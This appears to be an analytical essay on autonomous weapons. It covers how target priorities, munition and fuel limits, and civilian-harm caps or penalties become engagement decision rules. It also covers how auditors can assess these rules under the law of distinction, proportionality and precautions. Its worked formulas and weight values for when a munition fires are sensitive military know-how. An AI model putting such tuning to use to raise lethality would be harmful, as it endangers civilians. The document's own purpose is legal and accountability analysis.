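# Priorities, resource limits and proportionality in autonomous targeting: how engagement decisions arise and how they can be audited

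## Autonomous weapons, engagement decisions and the law of targeting

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further action by an operator. An engagement is a use of force against one selected person or object. The people who launch the weapon give it a priority ordering, which is a stated ranking of targets or goals. It has limited munitions and flight time, and sometimes a ceiling on expected civilian casualties. During the mission, the system uses a calculation called a decision rule to choose whether to engage, hold or keep searching, based on the priority ordering, sensor reports and remaining resources. The choice takes effect without any action by an operator, though one may be watching.

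The main written source of the law governing attacks is Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977, before most autonomous weapons existed. Its rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions depend heavily on what people knew and expected when they attacked. An autonomous weapon picks its targets after its users have finished planning, sometimes hours later, so the resulting harm may differ from what they expected.

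### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The definition above closely follows that of the United States Department of Defense, which covers any weapon that, once activated, can choose and attack targets "without further intervention by an operator", even if an operator supervises it and can override it. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, call this the standard view and find it too broad for most purposes, because it includes missile interceptors, missiles that home on radar signals, and even landmines. They would keep a simple base definition and then specify which functions are autonomous and what kind of target the system attacks. The distinction between functions matters for any audit, because a machine that tracks a target a person has already identified raises far fewer problems than one that finds the target itself.

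The Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems meets in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. On 4 September 2026 it agreed by consensus to characterize a lethal autonomous weapon system as weapons and technological components "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target, resulting in loss of life, without intervention by a human operating the system. The wording is not binding, and a conference of the Convention's parties in November ended without a mandate to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

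Aurel Sari points out a difficulty with that wording in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a post on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the European Journal of International Law. Earlier drafts used the phrase "functionally integrated" components, which suggested parts that the weapon needs to work. Components that merely operate together can form a looser network, in which one sensor captures the data, another node validates the target and a third fires, and the nodes may swap roles between engagements. Reconstructing such an engagement may require records from all of them.

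The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a December draft that the September report has since replaced, classed a system as autonomous even if a human operator had set the parameters of its targets. This bears directly on priority orderings, because a commander's ranked list specifies kinds of target and the weapon still picks the particular truck or radar.

A decision-support system, by contrast, is software that proposes or ranks targets for a human who decides whether to attack. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, written for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Blanchard and Bruun (2025) compare what happens when each kind of system mistakes a civilian for a combatant. An autonomous weapon attacks the civilian unless something prevents it, whereas a decision-support system displays a false recommendation that leads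 to harm only if a person believes it and acts on it.

The boundary between decision-support systems and autonomous weapons can shift with use. The American Patriot air-defence system has a manual mode, in which the operator decides whether to engage, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system engages the selected target independently. Blanchard and Bruun also warn of operators who passively approve whatever the software recommends. A decision-support system used this way is effectively an autonomous weapon, and many of the same questions about priorities and limits apply.

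### One engagement from search to assessment

Published military doctrines differ in detail, but Blanchard and Bruun condense several of them into a cycle of four phases: setting goals, developing targets and choosing the means of attack, executing the mission, and assessing the result. Decision-support software can appear in several of these phases, while an autonomous weapon operates during execution. A common breakdown of the weapon's work has six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Lundgren and Wood use it to locate autonomous functions. To explain the weapon's behaviour, it helps to divide the same work at the points where priorities and limits apply.

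In a hypothetical system, users have made mobile radars the first priority and supply trucks the second. The system begins by searching. Its flight time and the boundaries of its search area determine how much ground it can cover, and therefore which objects it could find. It will not attack a radar outside those boundaries, even though radars are its first priority.

The next step is detection, in which a sensor registers that something is there. Weather, distance and cover affect detection, and an object the sensor misses is left out of every later step. The system then classifies the detected object, usually by attaching a label and a degree of confidence, say 80 per cent that it is a military truck. The other 20 per cent includes the chance that it is a false target, meaning a civilian or other non-military object that the system may classify as a target.

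The system usually applies the priority ordering at the ranking step, when it compares the candidate targets it has found. An ordering that places radars above trucks does not determine how to rank an object that may be a radar against one that is certainly a truck. To resolve such cases, the decision rule needs more than the ordering, typically numerical values.

Most of the remaining limits affect the engagement decision itself. A system with many munitions can use one on a truck and still have others for a radar that may turn up later. If it has only one left, attacking the truck means giving up the expected future value of saving that munition. The engagement threshold reflects this tradeoff as the lowest target value at which the system will use a munition, given what it has left. Remaining flight time also matters, since a munition saved for a radar is worth little if the system is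 about to run out of fuel.

Limits on civilian harm also apply at this step, and designers can build them in two ways. A harm cap sets the maximum expected civilian casualties for one attack, however valuable the target is. A harm penalty subtracts a set amount from the target's value for each expected casualty, so a valuable enough target can outweigh it. Two systems that rank targets in the same order may therefore differ on whether to attack a radar beside a house.

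Assessment follows an engagement. If sensor data indicate that the target survived, a second attack will use another munition and more flight time, and the system must weigh that attack against other targets it might find. Each engagement also leaves fewer munitions for later ones, so an early engagement can change a later decision about an unrelated object.

Some of these limits are physical, such as fuel, and others are orders. The 2025 draft also proposed restricting the types of targets, the duration, the geographical scope and the number of engagements a system may undertake on its own, so that the people responsible can anticipate and control its effects. A system limited to two engagements may therefore turn back with fuel and munitions to spare.

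Many such orders belong to a military's rules of engagement, its own instructions on when and how force may be used. These rules must stay within the law and are often stricter, for reasons of policy, tactics or relations with allies. A commander might forbid any strike within 500 metres of a hospital, even one the law would permit. An autonomous weapon can apply such rules as excluded zones, excluded target types or a harm cap. An auditor can use a cap of two expected deaths as evidence of what the military ordered, but the treaty contains no such number.

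### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

The basic rule is distinction, set out in Article 48 of Additional Protocol I. The parties to a conflict must at all times distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and may direct their operations only against military objectives.

An object's status can depend on how people are using it, which makes it harder for a sensor to identify targets. *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), contrasts objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships, with objects that become targets through their use. For example, a civilian bus may carry soldiers for a time and then return to civilian service without any change in its appearance. The ICRC therefore wants states to restrict autonomous weapons to objectives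 that are military by nature.

The rule of proportionality limits the incidental harm to civilians that an attack on a military objective may cause. Article 51(5)(b) of Additional Protocol I prohibits an attack if the expected civilian deaths, injuries and damage would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". A lawful attack can therefore kill civilians, and the rule sets no fixed ratio of civilian harm to military advantage. It is disputed whether any calculation could make this comparison. Proportionality does not permit deliberate attacks on civilians, which the rule of distinction prohibits however large the military gain.

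The precautions in attack required by Article 57 are duties of conduct. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. They must choose means and methods that avoid or at least minimise civilian harm, and must call off the plan if they expect the harm to be excessive. Article 57(2)(b) also requires the attacker to cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. If no operator is following the engagement, meeting that duty depends on what the users arranged beforehand, such as a communication link or a function that makes the system hold fire. Article 57(3) requires an attacker who can choose between several objectives offering a similar military advantage to select the one expected to endanger civilians least. A rule that breaks ties between equally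 ranked targets by picking the nearest would not account for that danger.

The United States and Israel are not parties to the Protocol, but the ICRC considers all three rules customary law, which also binds states outside the treaty.

The words "expected" and "anticipated" mean that proportionality is judged by what the attacker could expect before the attack, on the information reasonably available. Suppose a commander has a depot watched for two days, finds no sign of civilians, and orders a strike that kills three people nobody had noticed in the cellar. The attack may well have been lawful. If another commander expects a strike on a single truck to kill thirty civilians and orders it anyway, the attack is unlawful even if, by luck, no civilian is harmed. A casualty count is evidence, sometimes strong, of what the attacker should have foreseen, but it cannot by itself settle whether the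 attack was proportionate.

The 2025 draft placed the obligations of humanitarian law on states, parties to armed conflict and individuals, and none on machines. Lundgren and Wood make the related point about language that machines execute processes and do not make decisions in any sense that matters to ethics or law. When a decision rule compares a harm estimate with a cap, it produces an output. The legal judgement belongs to whoever chose the cap, accepted the quality of the estimate and launched the weapon.

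Blanchard and Bruun explain that users of an autonomous weapon assess distinction and proportionality before they activate it. These assessments may not stay valid for as long as the system operates. For example, a commander might launch a system at noon over a road that has been empty all morning. At two o'clock a market opens beside the road, and ten minutes later the system engages a truck. The system may compute a new harm estimate at that moment, but quite possibly no human sees it. The legal inquiry is about the decision at noon, and whether the commander should have foreseen the market or set a shorter mission.

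### What an observer can see

An outside observer, such as a journalist, an investigator or an officer at headquarters without access to the system's data, can see which objects an autonomous weapon attacked and which it left alone, but very little of how those decisions arose. Suppose the weapon destroyed a radar and did not attack an ammunition truck parked beside a school. Several quite different decision processes could have led to that outcome, so the observer cannot infer restraint from the outcome alone.

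| Step at which the truck dropped out | What happened | Bearing on civilian protection |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Flight time ran out before the system reached the street | None |
| Detection | Trees hid the truck from the sensor | None |
| Classification | The software labelled the truck a civilian vehicle | An error that happened to spare the school |
| Ranking | The radar stood higher, and the last munition went to it | None; the school played no part |
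| Decision, engagement threshold | The system saved its last munition in case another radar appeared | None; the school played no part |
| Decision, harm cap | Expected casualties were above the cap | Restraint, under a cap that people chose |

The reasons for an attack can be just as unclear. If the system had struck the truck, it might have estimated zero deaths because its map did not show the school. Or it might have estimated five deaths but applied a harm penalty low enough for the truck's value to outweigh them. The crater would look the same in both cases. In the first case, an investigator would want to know why nobody had checked the map, and in the second, who had set the penalty and on what grounds.

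An engagement record would distinguish many of these histories by logging what the system detected and how it classified it, what options and resources it had, and what it did. But the record has limits. Blanchard and Bruun describe two obstacles to holding people accountable: complex software can produce outputs that are hard to explain, and a weapon's behaviour reflects choices that many people made at different stages, from design to use. Even a complete log contains the machine's estimates, so evidence of what the commander expected has to come from orders, briefings, test results and testimony.

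Any such weapon raises two questions. The first is how a priority ordering and a set of limits produce the engagements and refusals that an observer sees. The second is how much those engagements and refusals can establish about whether the people responsible complied with the law and whether the weapon did what they expected.

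## How a list of priorities becomes a decision rule

A commander who ranks radars above trucks has decided which to attack if the system finds one of each and can attack only one. The ranking leaves open whether two trucks matter more than one radar, and how much civilian harm attacking either would justify. Developers have to answer both questions before the software can choose, and they encode the answers as numbers, limits or a mixture of the two.

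### One list, three encodings

Suppose a system has two munitions and has found three targets. The commander's list puts A first, B second and C third. Developers have given each target a value, and the software has estimated the civilian casualties from attacking each one. To keep the arithmetic simple, each target needs one munition and every attack succeeds.

| Target | Value | Expected civilian casualties |
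|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 6 |
| B | 6 | 1 |
| C | 5 | 0 |

Each target j has a value v(j) and expected casualties h(j). The choice x(j) is 1 if the system attacks target j and 0 if it does not. With two munitions, the x(j) values can add up to at most 2.

Strict ranking, which mathematicians call lexicographic ordering, works like the order of words in a dictionary. The rule compares two plans on the top item and looks at the next item only if they tie:

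choose the plan with the largest (x(A), x(B), x(C)), comparing from left to right

Any plan that includes A ranks above any plan that leaves it out, and the best plan with A also includes B. The system therefore attacks A and B, with seven expected casualties, without using the values or the harm estimates to choose them.

With a harm penalty of λ per expected casualty, the rule becomes a weighted sum:

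maximise Σ x(j) × (v(j) − λ × h(j))

At a penalty of 1, A scores 10 − 6 = 4, while B and C score 5 each. The system attacks B and C, with one expected casualty.

A harm cap removes some targets before the comparison starts. If H is the cap, the rule is:

maximise Σ x(j) × v(j), attacking only targets with h(j) ≤ H

A cap of 5 rules out A, so the system again attacks B and C. An observer who saw only those two attacks could not tell whether the system used a cap or a penalty.

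*ASTOR* (2026), a benchmark for turning written requirements into optimisation problems, describes priority tiers and weighted penalties as two common ways to formalise preferences. It treats hard constraints separately because every acceptable solution must satisfy them.

The choice of number matters as much as the choice of form. With a penalty of λ per expected casualty, A scores 10 − 6λ and displaces C only if that exceeds 5. Replacing C with A adds five units of value and six expected casualties, so the swap happens only when λ is below 5/6. A developer who lowers the penalty from 0.9 to 0.8 therefore raises expected casualties from one to seven.

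| Rule | Targets attacked | Total value | Total expected casualties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict ranking | A and B | 16 | 7 |
| Penalty below 5/6 | A and B | 16 | 7 |
| Penalty of 1 | B and C | 11 | 1 |
| Penalty above 6, with the option to hold fire | C | 5 | 0 |
| Cap of 5 on each attack | B and C | 11 | 1 |
| Cap of 6 on each attack | A and B | 16 | 7 |
| Limit of 6 on the whole mission | A and C | 15 | 6 |

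A cap has a different weakness: harm below it has no effect on which targets the system chooses. If a new estimate put A's expected casualties at 5 instead of 6, the capped system would attack A and B. It would also treat two targets of equal value as tied if one attack endangered nobody and the other was expected to kill five people. Under Article 57(3) they are not tied, so a cap needs a further rule. The non-combatant casualty value in United States military practice is a real counterpart of a cap. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) uses this value to set thresholds for acceptable civilian harm.

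The two rows with a limit of 6 differ because one limit applies to each attack and the other to the whole mission. A and B each pass the per-attack limit, although their expected casualties total seven. The mission limit rules out that pair, so the system selects A and C.

No penalty leads to A and C, because that pair beats A and B only if the penalty is above 1 and beats B and C only if it is below 0.8. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) notes that, in general, a weighted sum cannot reach the non-convex parts of the Pareto front (the set of plans that cannot improve on one goal without losing on another). A developer who replaces a mission limit with a penalty, perhaps because the software is simpler, therefore makes some of the commander's options impossible to select.

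### Strict ranking under uncertainty

Strict ranking behaves oddly when the system is unsure what it has found, even though it seems the most faithful encoding because it adds nothing to the commander's list. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) traces this to continuity, an assumption of ordinary decision theory that strict ranking violates. Suppose someone prefers a radar to a truck and a truck to nothing. Continuity means that some gamble between the radar and nothing is exactly as good as the truck for certain. If the radar is worth 10 and the truck 6, that gamble is a 60 per cent chance of the radar.

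Under a strict ranking, any chance that one target is the higher-ranked item outweighs certainty that another is the lower-ranked one. A system that followed the ranking literally would fire at a blurred object with a 2 per cent chance of being a radar and leave a confirmed truck alone, which few commanders intend when they write "radars first".

Putting civilian protection at the top of the ranking produces the opposite extreme. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman describe preferences in which any chance of a critically unsafe outcome makes an option worse than every safe one. If civilian harm had that status in the example, the system would attack only C. With real sensors, the estimated chance of harm is almost never exactly zero, so the system would probably never fire. This rule is much stricter than the law of proportionality. In practice, a developer would treat small risks as zero,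 and the cut-off for "small" would be another number missing from the commander's list.

Weights can reproduce a strict ranking only in the situations their developers anticipated. Suppose A needed both munitions. With no harm penalty, the system would prefer B and C, worth 11 together, to A, worth 10. Raising A's value to 12 would restore the ranking, but two new targets worth 7 each would upset it again. *Cross-entropy optimization with prioritized constraints* (2026) reports a similar difficulty in a simulated navigation task with an obstacle to avoid and a lane to keep. A planner with a single weight cut through the forbidden area. Separate weights in a ratio of 25 to 1 protected the more important constraint, but the ratio had to be tuned for each environment.

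*Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026), which is about general AI systems, proposes a mixed structure. Legality and the protection of third parties may need to act as constraints that remove options first, with preferences used to choose among the rest. The paper notes that such constraints will often rest on probabilities and thresholds. For a weapon, the mixed structure would be a cap on harm followed by a penalty. The cap would exclude A however high its value rose, and the penalty would count harm against the options below the cap.

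### The weapon-target assignment problem

Military operations research has a standard formulation for sharing out munitions, the weapon-target assignment problem. The economist Alan Manne introduced it to the field in 1958, according to *Real-Time Heuristics and Metaheuristics for Static and Dynamic Weapon Target Assignments*. Pytlak, Kisiel and colleagues (2026), in *On Solving Large Scale Dynamic Weapon Target Assignment Problems*, state it for air defence, where the targets are incoming aircraft and missiles. Each target j has a value V(j), and each weapon i has a probability p(i, j) of destroying it. The choice x(i, j) is 1 if weapon i goes to target j and 0 otherwise. The planner's task is to:

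minimise Σ V(j) × Π (1 − p(i, j) × x(i, j))

The product, Π, runs over the weapons and gives the probability that target j survives everything fired at it. The sum runs over the targets, so the expression is the expected total value of the targets that survive.

Priorities affect the decision only through the values, but the order of attack also depends on the probabilities. In the example of A, B and C, if civilian harm is ignored and every munition has the same chance p of destroying its target, the first munition goes to A. Sending the second to A would remove a further 10 × p × (1 − p) of expected value, and sending it to B would remove 6 × p, so both munitions go to A if p is below 0.4. A commander who saw B left alone might suspect that someone had changed the priorities, when the only difference was a less reliable munition.

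This basic version has no term for civilian harm, and the planner must assign every weapon to a target, so it cannot hold one back. Both limits matter for attacks on the ground. In the dynamic version, new targets appear over time, so the planner must decide which weapons to save for later.

The best assignment used to be very hard to compute. The problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every large case quickly. In 2007, *Exact and Heuristic Algorithms for the Weapon-Target Assignment Problem* reported that no exact method could handle even 20 weapons and 20 targets. Pytlak and colleagues report that static problems with more than 10,000 of each can now be solved. An auditor who sees a strange assignment should still ask whether the software used an exact method or a shortcut, but the values and estimates are increasingly the more likely explanation.

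Some researchers have added civilian harm to the problem. In *Effect-based weapon-target assignment with minimised collateral damage*, Bogdanowicz, Tolano and Patel (2016) present an algorithm that achieves a required effect on each target while minimising both collateral damage and "overkill" (effect beyond what the planner asked for). They conclude that the reduction in collateral damage more than makes up for the extra overkill. That conclusion depends on how the two are weighed against each other, so a user who weighs them differently could disagree while accepting all the computations.

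In his dissertation at the United States Air Force Institute of Technology, *Minimization of Collateral Damage in Airdrops and Airstrikes*, Dillenburger (2012) compared rules for choosing where to aim in a single planned airstrike. One rule maximised the expected effect on the target while keeping collateral risk within a limit. Another minimised collateral risk while keeping the expected effect above a minimum. Dillenburger also formulated a weighted sum of the two goals.

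Across 100 randomly generated scenes, aiming straight at the target caused on average 176 per cent more collateral damage than the rule with the ceiling and 41 per cent more than the rule with the floor. The expected effect on the target was 26 and 14 per cent higher, respectively. Both rules served the same two goals, but their results differed widely because of which goal had the fixed limit and where Dillenburger set it. The ceiling also produced some odd results, in one scene moving the aim point almost 27 metres from the target, well outside the weapon's assumed lethal range. The rule met its limit by wasting the munition, which is a good reason to give any capped system the option of holding fire.

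### A published rule for search munitions

Gillen's master's thesis at the same institute, *Cooperative Behavior Schemes for Improving the Effectiveness of Autonomous Wide Area Search* (2001), sets out a complete decision rule and the score used to judge it. Gillen simulated eight munitions searching a large area for up to 20 minutes. A munition that classified an object as a target attacked it at once and sent its location and apparent priority to the others. Each of the others then applied the rule to decide whether to leave its search path and join the attack. Priority therefore affected only which attacks other munitions joined, not whether a munition attacked an object it had classified as a target itself.

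A munition joined when this sum exceeded 1:

w1 × time + w2 × priority + w3 × range rate − w4 × extra munitions

Time is the share of the 20 minutes that has passed. The thesis lists this factor as "fuel remaining", but it rises as the fuel runs down, so an auditor who had only the list of factors would misread its direction. Priority is 1 for a high-priority target, 0.5 for a low-priority one and 0 for anything else. Range rate runs from 0, when the munition is flying straight towards the target, to 1, when it is flying straight away. The last term counts the munitions already committed to the target beyond the first, which discourages sending too many to the same target.

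In this example, all four weights are 0.6, the middle of the range that Gillen tested. The munition's distance from the target is constant, so range rate is 0.5, and only one munition has committed. The sum then exceeds 1 when the time and priority values add up to more than about 1.17. A high-priority target passes that total after 200 seconds and a low-priority one after 800.

Under this rule, waiting ten minutes has the same effect as raising a target from low to high priority, even though the target has not changed in that time and the commander's list is the same as it was at launch. The rule sets no minimum priority that a target must reach before the other factors count. Even an object with a priority of 0 would pass after 800 seconds if the munition were flying directly away from it. In the simulation, the classification step screened out objects that the software had labelled as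 non-targets before the sum was calculated. An auditor would need to confirm that a real system had such a step, because the formula alone does not exclude those objects.

Gillen then searched for the weights that performed best in each of four scenarios. With clustered targets and a weak warhead, the best weights were 0.77 for time, 0.14 for priority, 0.35 for range rate and 0 for extra munitions. With range rate again at 0.5, a high-priority target passes after about 1,068 seconds and a low-priority one after about 1,177, so the advantage of high priority shrinks from ten minutes to less than two. Favouring time was sensible because munitions that join late have already searched most of the area.

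With widely scattered targets and the same warhead, the best weights were 0.48 for priority and 0.71 for time, which makes high priority worth nearly seven minutes. Gillen also tested each scenario's best weights in the other scenarios. Most combinations performed at most 2 per cent better than munitions that did not cooperate, and some performed worse. How strongly a target's priority affects the munitions' behaviour therefore depends on the battlefield the developers expected, and a commander who knows only the priority list cannot see this.

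The threshold itself stayed at 1 throughout, whereas some rules raise or lower it as munitions run out.

### The exchange rate inside a score

To find the best weights, Gillen needed a measure of success, and combined four. Three of them counted hits or kills on real targets. The fourth was the only one that took account of mistakes:

score = 2 × high-priority hits + low-priority hits − non-target hits

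Hitting a low-priority target is worth 1 and hitting a high-priority target is worth 2. Hitting a non-target, whether military or civilian, incurs a harm penalty of 1, in the sense used above. One hit on a high-priority target therefore makes up for two such mistakes. The penalty applies to each hit, regardless of the number of casualties, so hitting a full bus incurs the same penalty as hitting an empty lorry.

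Gillen explains the score with an example. One munition strikes a low-priority target that another has already destroyed, and the score rises by 1. A different munition hits a non-target, and the score falls by 1, so the wasted shot offsets the hit on the non-target.

The thesis studied effectiveness and does not claim that this exchange rate reflects law or ethics. The rate still influenced the weights, because the search favoured weights that raised the score. A military that adopted weights found this way would also adopt the exchange rate, even if nobody had asked a commander or a lawyer about it.

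A combined score can also obscure whether harm has increased, even when the score includes that harm. In the clustered scenario with the weak warhead, cooperation raised the average score from 8.04 to 8.72 and the average number of hits on real targets from 6.08 to 6.515. Subtracting hits on real targets from the score leaves high-priority hits minus non-target hits, which rose from 1.96 to about 2.2. The averages do not show whether non-target hits fell or rose by less than high-priority hits did, so an auditor should ask for the separate counts.

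### Weights derived from simulations

In all of these rules, a person sets the harm penalty or chooses the score that determines it. Akay, Tolley and Abbass (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command*, instead propose deriving the weights of ethical attributes from simulation data, because commanders may want to explore too many simulated situations for a human to judge the ethics of each one. They assume that acceptable measures already exist for attributes such as proportionality, and ask how to combine them.

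They give less weight to an attribute that hardly varies, because it does little to separate the options. They write that if casualties stay high in every scenario, then "casualties contribute less to the decision and should be given less weight".

Reducing the weight on casualties because they vary little gains nothing when every available attack would kill the same number of civilians, since casualties then cannot help anyone choose between the attacks, whatever their weight. It does harm when casualties differ between options. One course of action might kill about twenty people in every simulated situation and another about two. Casualties would vary little under each, but the difference between the two should dominate the choice. Holding fire is often an option too, and proportionality requires the attacker to compare the expected harm of an attack with the military advantage expected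 from that attack, whatever the alternatives would do.

The formulas in the paper do not reliably produce the stated consequence either. For each attribute, the main method takes the variance under each course of action and divides it by the total across all of them, giving shares p. It then computes the entropy of those shares, a measure of how evenly they are spread:

E = −Σ p × log₂ p

An attribute's weight is its entropy divided by the sum of all the attributes' entropies. Entropy depends only on the relative sizes of the variances, so an attribute that varies equally little under every course of action gets the highest possible entropy.

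Suppose casualties have a variance of 0.01 under each of two courses of action. Each then has half of the total variance, so the entropy is 1. In the paper's own example, force protection has variances of 7.0 and 2.5, which give an entropy of about 0.83. Casualties would then get 55 per cent of the weight, even though force protection varies far more. If the second casualty variance were 0.0001 instead of 0.01, the weight on casualties would fall to about 9 per cent, even though the change in variance is tiny and casualties are almost constant in both cases.

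Akay and colleagues also offer a version of the method that includes an expert's expectations, which reverses the result in their example. With simulation data alone, force protection has a weight of 0.54 and proportionality 0.46, and the first of two scenarios for using the weapon ranks higher. Adding the expert's expectations raises the weight of proportionality to 0.93, and the second, more ethically complex scenario ranks higher. The researchers take this as evidence that human judgement is important.

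The weight in this version depends on how far the simulated shares differ from those the expert expected. The expert expected proportionality to split 10 to 90 between the scenarios, and the simulation gave 20 to 80. If the expert had predicted the split exactly, proportionality would have received no weight. The weight therefore reflects the error in the expert's prediction, which is a poor measure of importance.

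Their main reply to such worries is that people exercise judgement before and after the simulation. Beforehand, the decision-maker approves each measure and sets its range to reflect how much the attribute matters. Afterwards, the commander chooses from a few options the simulation produced. The first point has some force, because a wide range for casualties leads to large differences in the averages that the weights multiply. The second is weaker, because the commander never sees an option that the weights have already eliminated.

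The reply fails for another use the paper proposes, in which an autonomous system could run such simulations on board, derive the weights itself and then decide whether to fire at a target. No commander would choose among the results, and according to the paper, the method can also work without an expert's expectations. Human judgement would then affect the decision only through the measures someone approved before launch.

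## How limited munitions and time change which targets are engaged

Most of the decision rules above choose among targets that the system has already found. A searching weapon usually finds targets one at a time, and it must engage or pass over each one before it can detect the next. A truck may then be worth attacking, but not with the last munition. The engagement threshold therefore changes during the mission even if nobody edits the priority list.

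### Deriving the threshold

Suppose the system has k munitions and will have n more encounters after this one. Assume for now that every munition destroys its target, that each encounter presents one target, and that the system cannot return to a target it has passed over. Let V(n, k) be the highest total value the system can expect from n later encounters with k munitions.

Engaging a target worth v brings v now and leaves one munition fewer, for a total of v + V(n, k − 1). Holding brings nothing now and leaves V(n, k). Engaging is therefore at least as good as holding when:

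v ≥ V(n, k) − V(n, k − 1)

The right-hand side is the munition's opportunity cost, the future value the system gives up by having one fewer munition. This is the engagement threshold, because the rule compares the target's value with it.

To find V, the software works backwards from the end of the mission. V(0, k) is zero because no targets remain, and V(n, 0) is zero because no munitions do. In every other case:

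V(n, k) = average of max[ v + V(n − 1, k − 1), V(n − 1, k) ]

Here v is the value of the next target. The first term in the brackets is the result of engaging it, the second is the result of letting it pass, and "max" takes the larger. The average covers the possible values of v, each weighted by its probability. Someone has to supply those probabilities, so every threshold depends on a forecast of the targets the system will meet.

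### A radar worth 10 and a truck worth 4

In this example, the system is looking at a truck, worth 4. Each later encounter has a 0.2 chance of being a radar, worth 10, and is otherwise another truck.

With one munition and no encounters remaining, holding gains nothing, so the system engages. If one encounter remains, the saved munition is worth 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 4 = 5.2 on average. That exceeds the value of engaging now, which is 4, so the system holds.

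With two munitions and one encounter remaining after the truck, the system can attack the truck and still have a munition for the next target, so the opportunity cost is zero and it engages. If two encounters remain, keeping both munitions has an expected value of 5.2 per encounter, or 10.4 in total. With only one munition left, the system would use it on the first target if that were a radar and otherwise save it for the last encounter, for an expected value of 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 5.2 = 6.16. Attacking the truck would therefore give up 4.24, slightly more than the truck is worth, so the system holds.

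The same steps give the opportunity cost in other situations:

| Encounters remaining after this one | One munition | Two munitions | Three munitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 5.20 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 6.16 | 4.24 | 0 |
| 3 | 6.93 | 4.62 | 4.05 |
| 4 | 7.54 | 5.08 | 4.16 |

The system engages less valuable targets when it has more munitions or less time left. In this example, it always engages a radar, but it engages a truck only when it has more munitions than remaining encounters. Until then, it loses nothing by waiting, because every encounter offers a truck or a more valuable target.

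In a real search, the system may not find another target before its fuel runs out, so the value of saving a single munition is 5.2 multiplied by the chance that it will. If that chance is below about 77 per cent, the value of saving the munition is less than 4, and the system attacks the truck. Flight time therefore affects the decision by changing how many more encounters the system can expect. A headwind that shortens the remaining search could change the decision from holding to attacking.

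### Civilian harm and the end of the mission

Suppose that attacking the truck is expected to cause three civilian casualties, while attacking later targets poses no risk to civilians. With a harm penalty of 1 per casualty, the truck's net value is 4 − 3 = 1. The system engages the truck only when the opportunity cost is 1 or less, which happens at the end of the mission or when there are more munitions than remaining encounters.

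Every opportunity cost in the table is either zero or above 4, so the system makes the same decision about this truck as it would about one on an empty road. The penalty would change the decision if the opportunity cost were between 1 and 4. With one munition and a 50 per cent chance of one more encounter, for instance, the opportunity cost is 2.6, so the system would attack the truck on the empty road but not this one.

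Low fuel by itself changes neither the expected harm nor the military advantage that proportionality compares. If the system passes over the truck early and attacks it at the end, only the value of keeping the munition has changed. The rule allowed three casualties from the start, since 3 is less than 4. A commander who interpreted the early refusals as concern for civilians would be badly mistaken.

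With a harm cap of 2, the system never engages the truck, however many munitions it has and however little time is left. A penalty above 4/3 would also rule this truck out, because its net value would be negative.

Setting V(0, k) to zero makes an unused munition worthless, which adds to the pressure to attack late. That value may be accurate for a munition that cannot be recovered. If the system can return with unused munitions, the developers could give each one a final value. With a final value of 2, the opportunity cost never falls below 2, so the system never attacks the truck, which has a net value of 1.

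A cap can also affect targets it does not cover. Suppose every radar is in a town and attacking one would exceed the cap. The system then has a 0.8 probability of finding a truck at the next encounter and otherwise finds nothing it may attack, so a saved munition is worth only 3.2. With one munition and one encounter remaining, the system now attacks a truck on an empty road that it would have passed over without the cap. The cap protects the people near the radars but also makes attacks on trucks more frequent, which the commander who set it may not have expected.

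### Uncertain hits and targets that shoot back

The example assumes that every weapon hits its target and that nothing threatens the system. *A Sequential Partial Information Bomber-Defender Shooting Problem* (Kalyanam, Casbeer and Pachter, 2020) drops both assumptions. A bomber carries identical weapons and visits a fixed sequence of ground targets of known value. Each weapon destroys its target with probability p. A surviving target fires back, and the bomber survives with probability s. If it survives, it can attack the same target again or move on.

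With k weapons in hand and a target worth r, the bomber should fire when:

p × r ≥ V(k) − [p + (1 − p) × s] × V(k − 1)

V now refers to the targets further along the route. The expression in square brackets is the bomber's chance of surviving the engagement, either because it destroys the target or because the return fire misses. A shot therefore uses up a weapon and puts the rest of the mission at risk.

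Kalyanam and colleagues proved that this threshold falls as the number of weapons left rises, and that it rises or stays the same as the number of targets left rises. An earlier paper, *Optimal Threshold Policy for Sequential Weapon Target Assignment* (2016), gives a similar rule for targets that do not shoot back. The bomber attacks a target only if it has more than a certain number of weapons left, and that number differs from target to target. A commander would probably find this form easier to understand, because it translates directly into an instruction such as "if fewer than three weapons are left, do not attack trucks".

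Suppose p is 0.5, s is 0.8, and one target worth 10 remains after the present one. The threshold is 5 with one weapon, 2.5 with two and 1.5 with three. A truck worth 4 has an expected gain of 2, so the bomber attacks it when carrying three weapons but not when carrying one or two. The threshold never falls below about 0.83, however many weapons it carries, because every shot exposes the bomber to return fire. Plentiful munitions would lower the threshold to zero only if attacking carried no risk to the system.

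The model has no term for civilian harm. It also gives no value to a weapon left over at the end, so the bomber always fires at the last target if it can.

### Where the pattern fails

These results depend on the bomber learning at once whether it has destroyed a target. Kalyanam and colleagues also considered surviving targets that fire back only some of the time. If a target doesn't fire back, it may be destroyed or merely silent. They constructed a counterexample in which the bomber should fire even though the expected gain is below the opportunity cost.

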